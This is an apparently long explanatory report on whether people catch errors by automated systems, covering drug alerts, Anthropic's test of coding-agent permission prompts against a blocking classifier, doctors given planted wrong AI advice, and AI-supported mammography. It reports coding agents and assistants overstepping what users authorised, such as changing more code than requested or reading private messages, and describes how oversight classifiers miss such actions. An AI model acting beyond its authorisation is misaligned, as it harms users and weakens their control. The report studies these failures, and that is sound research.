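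Better prescribing does not always make patients healthier, and few studies measure both. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of drug alerts, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Only about ten studies measured effects on patients, and seven of those found a benefit. In one of the seven, a randomised trial in intensive care by Bakker and colleagues, alerts about drug interactions reduced the use of high-risk combinations and shortened patients' stays.

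Some of the best recent evidence comes from the INSPIRE trials, which tested prompts about antibiotics at 92 American hospitals. Doctors often give broad-spectrum antibiotics in case a patient has drug-resistant bacteria, although few patients do. According to ContagionLive, an algorithm estimated each patient's risk, and the prompt recommended a narrower drug only if the risk was below 10%. If the estimates were right, this advice suited more than nine in ten of those patients. Most drug alerts, by contrast, warn about something rare and are usually false.

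Shryock (2025) reports in *Targeted alerts may help doctors choose the right antibiotics* that the prompts reduced the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics by 28% for skin infections and 35% for abdominal infections. Patients did not stay in hospital longer or go to intensive care at a different rate, according to CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections*. The hospitals that used the prompts also trained their doctors and sent them reports on their own prescribing, so the prompts may not account for the whole reduction.

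## Developers who approve a coding agent's actions

A coding agent's permission prompt is a request for a person to approve something the machine is about to do, whereas a drug alert is a warning about a doctor's own order. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a programming task in many steps. To fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs commands to test the result, and tries again if a test fails. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers in a 2025 survey said they used AI agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

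Before a step that could do damage, the agent may pause and show the developer the command it is about to run. She can approve it, reject it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. This may be her last chance to catch a mistake, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

When a developer approves a coding agent's action, she consents to a risk to her computer and data. She is also supposed to review whether the action fits the task. The approval prompt often gives her too little information for either. It may show the name of a script but not what the script will do to her files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.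 According to Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a developer looking at an opaque command has the power and authority to stop it but lacks the understanding that effective oversight also requires.

### Anthropic's experiment

The largest test of whether people catch dangerous commands comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action.

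Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

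Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table are derived from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, so the testers were almost useless as a second check. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through.

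Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like alert fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. As with drug alerts, that figure alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But when Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*, just under half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

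Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers careful about approving its commands. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How many harmless commands each would stop

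The catch rates mean little without the false override rate, here the share of harmless commands that the reviewer blocks, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers also answered routine prompts, which could have supplied this figure, but Anthropic does not report it for them or for the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. In the usage data, users reject 3% of prompts, so if dangerous commands are rare, users cannot be wrongly rejecting much more than 3% of the harmless ones.

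Suppose 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous. At these rates, people would catch about 14 of the dangerous commands and stop up to 3,000 harmless ones. The classifier would catch 89 and stop about 400 harmless ones.

Neither the classifier nor the developers pass the break-even rule, since both stop more harmless commands than dangerous ones. But after a needless block the agent usually only has to try again, while a dangerous command could destroy a database. The classifier reduces total harm if a missed dangerous command is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless block. For developers, it must be more than about 220 times as bad. Many of their rejections were probably not mistakes, since a developer may have changed her mind, but even if only a tenth were needless, the threshold would be about 22.

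This calculation is only rough because the rates come from different settings. The 10,000 staff actions may include some that would never have triggered a prompt, which would make the classifier look less intrusive than it is. Still, the 0.4% figure makes it unlikely that the classifier reached 89% just by blocking nearly everything.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

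The testers also risked little, because they were not working on their own code. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. By that standard, some of the testers' carelessness was reasonable, and a developer working on her company's live database might do much better than 13.6%. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have helped them.

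Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether some people reliably catch dangerous commands, or whether people who miss one become more careful afterwards. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which may also have made the task easier for the classifier. Anthropic tested the earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Staff had refused some of those 52 actions, so people do sometimes catch them. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

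Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

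People who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions and let through 94.1% of necessary ones. The catch rate was far higher than in Anthropic's experiment, but there were only 18 prompts, they were in plain language, and more than a third described unrequested actions. Some approvals of unrequested actions may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

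In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and passed those it flagged to the user to decide. It flagged all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. Users approved 46% of the unrequested actions, and the group blocked no more of them than the people who had reviewed everything. The model's perfect detection did not help because users still made the final decision. Auto mode instead blocks a flagged action, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user.

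### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how far the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

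Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real projects with real consequences. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and ten serious accidents. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the accidents, the accident rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the accident rate across all sessions, and preferably assign the modes at random.

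### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single commands. Anthropic did not test why, but there are some likely reasons. A task may have one plan and dozens of commands, so plans are less tiring to review. A single command gives the developer little context, so a plan is easier to compare with what she asked for. If she rejects a plan, she can ask for a different approach before the agent has done any work, whereas rejecting a command may only stall the job. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

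Interviews with 17 experienced developers fit this explanation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that the developers put effort into planning with the agent and reviewing the finished code, but rarely watched the agent work. They planned carefully, in part to avoid repairs later.

The 39% may have little to do with safety, though, because developers can reject a plan for being too complicated or because they prefer another design. To test whether developers notice danger in plans, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in one, as Anthropic did with single commands.

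*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask developers to approve a plan instead of each step. This works only if the agent keeps to the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers tended to treat a plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. But in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested. The agent's commands therefore need a separate check against the plan.

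### Agreeing to many actions at once

Phone apps ask for permission either at installation or when they first need something, such as the camera. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither approach suits agents, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list them at the start, and there are too many to ask the user about each one.

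An alternative to asking users for approval is to predict their answers. Researchers asked 205 people what data they would share with an imaginary assistant, then built a model that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy. This could spare people many prompts, but about one prediction in seven would be wrong. Even a correct prediction is not consent. A doctor who correctly guesses that a patient would accept an operation still has to ask her.

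A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The share of unrequested activity they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who set no rules and reviewed each action individually. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test this.

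Auto mode replaces most of these decisions with a single setting. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A developer who has never changed the setting may have only dismissed a notice, which is about as much consent as most people give to a chatbot's terms. This is still better in one respect than clicking through hundreds of prompts, because it is easier to understand that software will check the agent's actions and sometimes miss a dangerous one than to understand the commands. Neither arrangement involves consent from outsiders, such as customers whose records the agent might delete.

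### What to leave to people

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Agents produce more than people can follow, so people fall back on quick habits, such as approving anything that sounds confident. They also get less practice at the work themselves and may gradually lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. If companies then train agents on users' approvals, they could end up favoring easily skimmed plans over sound ones.

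The evidence for this is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the claim about tired reviewers, but those testers may have been fully alert again the next morning. For lasting harm, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is a different task from checking an agent. Their worry about the training loop is reasonable, but they have not shown that it is happening.

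Some researchers doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of its plan as it unfolds. Experience does not seem to be making developers more careful so far. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the danger clearly did not stop most of these developers from approving actions without close review, though it probably was not the cause.

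The opposing view is that machines should do the routine checks so that people can concentrate on rare, consequential choices. Anthropic takes roughly this position, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If people catch only about one dangerous command in seven, replacing their routine approvals with automated checks loses little protection.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend automated checks, limits on what an agent may do without approval, and reviewing related changes together. But they would use automated checks for things that need no judgement, whereas Anthropic's classifier has to judge whether the user agreed to an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission.

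A developer can easily answer that kind of question, because she knows whether "clean up the old branches" meant deleting her colleagues' copies too. Asking her what she meant therefore seems better than asking whether a command is safe. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% before it changed critical or security-sensitive code.

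Even so, a person who sees only the rare, difficult cases may be out of practice when they see one, as Bainbridge warned about factory operators. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and that employers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses one might take a break or retrain. Planting errors would make Anthropic's one-off test routine and give reviewers practice at spotting dangers they seldom meet. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk that employers would also be able to use it to monitor their staff, and developers who already resent the prompts may not welcome fake ones.

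## Doctors given wrong AI advice

Medical researchers also test whether people catch planted errors by giving doctors written cases with wrong AI diagnoses and measuring how much worse the doctors do. Doctors ought to be harder to mislead than developers clicking through permission prompts, because doctors have years of relevant training and usually more time for each decision. Researchers have also tried to make people more alert with courses on AI, warnings, and designs that make them think before they see the advice.

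### Training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

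Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's advance registration in the AEA RCT Registry, participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Doctors averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top diagnosis alone was 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

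These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because half the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If the errors didn't affect scores on those cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each case that did contain one. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, doctors who read the flawed advice lost closer to 40 points on each case with an error.

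The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training. Because every doctor took the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. To find out, researchers would have to give the course to a randomly chosen half of the doctors and then put errors in the advice that both halves receive.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. An earlier trial, also in Pakistan, did include one. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which 58 doctors with AI training completed, those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, even doctors who got wrong advice half the time did much better than doctors with no AI. That assumption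 is very uncertain, but the comparison is a reason not to conclude that using ChatGPT lowered doctors' scores by 14 points.

The earlier trial's abstract presents its result as evidence that doctors need AI education, although both of its groups had received the training. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had found no significant benefit from giving doctors a language model. Training might explain why the Pakistani doctors gained so much more, but so might differences in the doctors, the cases or the model. A course that teaches doctors to get more out of a good model won't necessarily teach them to spot a bad answer, and it could even make them more trusting.

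Medical experience seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
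| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more often than right. A hospital that checked its radiologists only on cases the AI got right could not tell which of them would catch the AI's mistakes.

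### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups got errors in three of the six recommendations, but one group also got a "nudge". When these doctors opened the advice, they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic-light signal for that case.

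According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light turned red if their average confidence was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange if it was higher but below 100%. It turned green only if all three models rated their confidence at 100%.

The doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or very small. The second trial had no group with sound advice, so nobody knows how many points the wrong advice took away or what share of them the nudge recovered. The 14-point loss in the 2025 trial is not a reliable estimate of the loss in the second, which used a newer model.

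The nudge cautioned doctors and also showed them which recommendations to doubt, in effect giving them a second opinion on each case. Such case-specific information can help a doctor catch more errors without rejecting more correct answers. The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the light and how much from the reminder about accuracy.

The light may also work less well outside the experiment. One of the three models judging ChatGPT-5.1's advice was GPT-5.1 itself, which may be better at spotting errors that a researcher has inserted than errors it would make on its own. If all three models are wrong in the same way, the light will be green beside a wrong answer, giving the doctor another reason to believe it. Testing the light on ChatGPT's own mistakes would show whether it is less reliable for them.

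### Warnings before the task

A one-sentence warning on a screen is much easier to add than a traffic light, which takes several models and some engineering to build. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested whether such a warning is enough. Instead of clinicians, they recruited 175 university students for their first experiment, and 198 and 243 people from an online recruitment site for the other two.

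Participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each picture of a tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures. It was right for 50 and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mixture of 60% one colour and 40% the other. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI, and these answers showed whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

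The warning appeared once, before the 60 pictures. In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows the share of wrong answers on the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong. For the second experiment, it averages the results of groups that Vicente and Matute report separately.

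| Experiment | What participants read | Wrong answers with the AI | Wrong answers afterwards, without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

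People who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer than half as many of these errors as people who read neither figure, but the difference was statistically clear only in the second half of the AI's errors. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their results lean in that direction, but the 13% and 20% groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that the wording matters.

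The general warning is harder to assess because it nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on, although the procedure was nearly the same. In the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. Once the AI was off in the third experiment, the warned group again made fewer errors than the unwarned group, but the difference was not significant.

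People who never had the AI's help got only 4% of these pictures wrong. Across all 60 pictures in the third experiment, people without the AI were right about 97% of the time, people with it about 94%, and the AI alone 83%. People checking the AI therefore corrected most of its errors, but they would have done better without it.

People who used the AI in the third experiment followed its wrong advice and made mistakes they could easily have avoided, even though they knew roughly how often it was wrong. More than 80% of them said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. Warning people about errors they already know about can therefore have only a limited effect.

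In the first experiment, the warning did not make people noticeably worse on the pictures the AI got right, so it seems to have done little harm. It might do more on a harder task, where people are less sure of their own answers. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts a person's quick judgement to make them think. Doctors used it before AI, for example in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", when a doctor stops to consider what else the illness could be. With an AI system, people usually record their own answer before seeing the system's. The idea is that people rarely examine each recommendation, and instead form a general impression of how good the system is, then follow or ignore it out of habit.

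The best-known early support comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of which were wrong. One group chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and another saw it only after clicking a button. Overall, these groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation.

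Forcing reduced the problem, but people in these groups still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer who introduced such a design could expect complaints. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the staff who most needed to improve might improve the least.

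Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

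The most direct challenge to human oversight comes from the study *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) gives its main figures. The researchers gave 48 doctors an AI that classified heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

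Six of the 48 doctors mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. In the last block, doctors who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few doctors, chance may account for part of that gap, but the result does not support the idea that requiring people to form an opinion first protects them when a system breaks down.

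The doctors did not reliably override the failing system, as Neely emphasises, but they did not simply obey it either. When every answer from the AI was wrong, they were still right about 58% of the time, so they corrected about 58% of its errors. They also seem to have rejected too many of its answers when it was reliable. At 90% reliability, following the AI every time would have scored 90%, but the doctors scored about 81%. They must have overturned about a tenth of its correct answers even if they caught none of its errors, and more if they caught some.

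The experiment has limits, which Neely acknowledges. It tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

### What the reviewer knows without the AI

The difference between the meal study and the heart-sound study may come down to how good people's own answers were. Let *u* be the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer would have got right unaided, and *k* the share of those right answers that she keeps after seeing the AI disagree. If she never corrects an error just because the disagreement made her think again, her catch rate is

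*c* = *uk*

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, *u* was about 0.96, estimated from the group that had no AI. The unwarned group had a catch rate of 0.65, so *k* was about 0.68. They gave up nearly a third of the right answers they would otherwise have reached, and almost all of their errors came from deferring to the AI. Recording their own answers before seeing the AI's might have helped them, because this is meant to raise *k*.

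Committing to a first answer cannot raise *u*. A doctor who would be right about only half of the cases that the AI gets wrong can catch at most half of its errors by sticking to her first answer. In the last block of the heart-sound study, the sounds and the display contradicted each other, so the doctors' first answers may have been poor. Committing to a poor answer could make a doctor defend it, which might explain why the forcing group did worse, but this is only a guess.

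The formula leaves out the errors that a reviewer corrects because the AI made her reconsider. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that these corrections may matter a lot for hard decisions. They gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors had to decide how much fluid and how much blood pressure-raising medication to give. The advice, including its mistakes, came from a real AI system, and five experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

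Doctors would have chosen the best treatment only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the system's single recommendation. Those who saw the recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, and those who had no advice did so 47.1% of the time. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that bad advice did not make these doctors' choices worse.

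Doctors chose the exact treatment that the AI recommended about 27% of the time, compared with 8% for doctors who had not seen the recommendation. They did not follow good advice significantly more often than bad advice. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a slightly different treatment, such as a little more fluid, and these small adjustments were far more likely to be right than larger departures from the advice. A few doctors wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Vicente and Matute's participants had to classify tissue samples as positive or negative, so they could not make small adjustments, which may be one reason they did worse with AI than without it.

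Sivaraman and colleagues also tried two formats meant to leave doctors more room to think. One listed several treatments to consider, and the other listed treatments to avoid. Doctors chose the best treatment 47.9% of the time with the first list and 42.9% with the second, no better than with no advice. One doctor complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Making people think harder seems to help only if they are thinking about the patient, and these doctors may have spent their effort working out what the AI meant.

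It also matters whether people notice the AI's mistakes, but noticing them is not enough by itself. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, while most doctors in the heart-sound study did not notice that theirs had stopped working. A general warning would not give either group the information it needed, because the first already knew that the AI was fallible and the second needed to know that it had just become much worse. The traffic light is more promising because it flags particular answers, but it depends on software that can detect when the advice is wrong. If software can do that reliably, a hospital might do better to withhold the doubtful advice than to show it with a red light.

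### How often the advice was wrong

Errors planted in trials are much more common than the errors a good system would make. In Qazi and colleagues' trials, three of every six recommendations contained a planted error. The radiologists got wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms, and Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong 17% of the time. Researchers plant errors this often because rarer errors would require larger trials. If an AI erred once in 100 cases, a trial with six cases per doctor would need about 17 doctors for a single error to appear.

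High error rates in experiments exaggerate the average harm. Qazi and colleagues' 2025 result implies a loss of about 28 points per flawed case. If a system were wrong in 5% of cases, the same loss per flawed case would lower a doctor's average score by only 1.4 points, and the benefit of correct advice in the other 95% could easily outweigh that.

For the patient whose advice is wrong, the bias probably runs the other way, because doctors are likely to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, like the inspectors who miss rare targets. Suppose a doctor loses 50 points on each wrong recommendation instead of 28. At an error rate of 5%, her average falls by only 2.5 points, so a hospital that looked at averages would hardly notice that the few patients with wrong advice were much worse off.

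Real errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across cases. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their system on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the original doctors had done. The advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal signs and for those with a wide range of plausible treatments. Doctors also find such cases hard, so a real system may tend to fail where they are least able to catch it. Studies that plant errors in ordinary cases would then overestimate how well doctors catch real ones.

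Evidence from actual practice is more limited but somewhat more reassuring. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer readings of heart tracings that had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught about three quarters of these errors, perhaps because heart-tracing software is familiar and they can look at the tracing themselves. They accepted the other quarter, and 10% of all the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

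*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist visits. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and the two groups of doctors did not differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors were apparently still making their own judgments. However, the researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show what the doctors would have done with a convincing wrong answer.

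## Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together on real patients. In Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), radiologists who used AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and did little more than half as much reading. The trial involved real AI errors rather than ones planted by researchers, and a two-year follow-up showed which women developed cancer after a negative result.

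### How the trial divided the reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray) because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Because this gain is small and many countries are short of breast radiologists, the MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

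After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. It separately flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made the final decision in both groups and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

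The radiologists read each mammogram once before turning on the marks, much like doctors who record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But they saw the risk score from the start, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence them. A radiologist should need stronger evidence to recall a woman whose mammogram is scored low-risk than one whose mammogram is scored high-risk, though this helps only if the scores are accurate.

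The scores sorted the women well. This table covers the AI group among the first 80,000 women in the trial.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Mammograms per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Second readers therefore concentrated on about 7% of the women, who had 85% of the cancers found. The table may overstate how well the program detects cancer, because radiologists who saw a low score may have looked less carefully and missed a cancer. But in earlier studies of past mammograms, the same version also gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

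The program was much worse at recognising interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, and gave only 45% of them a score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers.

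Women learned about the trial from their invitation letters and text reminders and could opt out at the appointment, but only 172 of 106,106 did. The ethics authority had waived written consent, and as with AI scribes, the low number of refusals does not show how many people read the notice. Whether or not the women read it, they had another protection, because the researchers could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5.

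### What the trial found

The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results.

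| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

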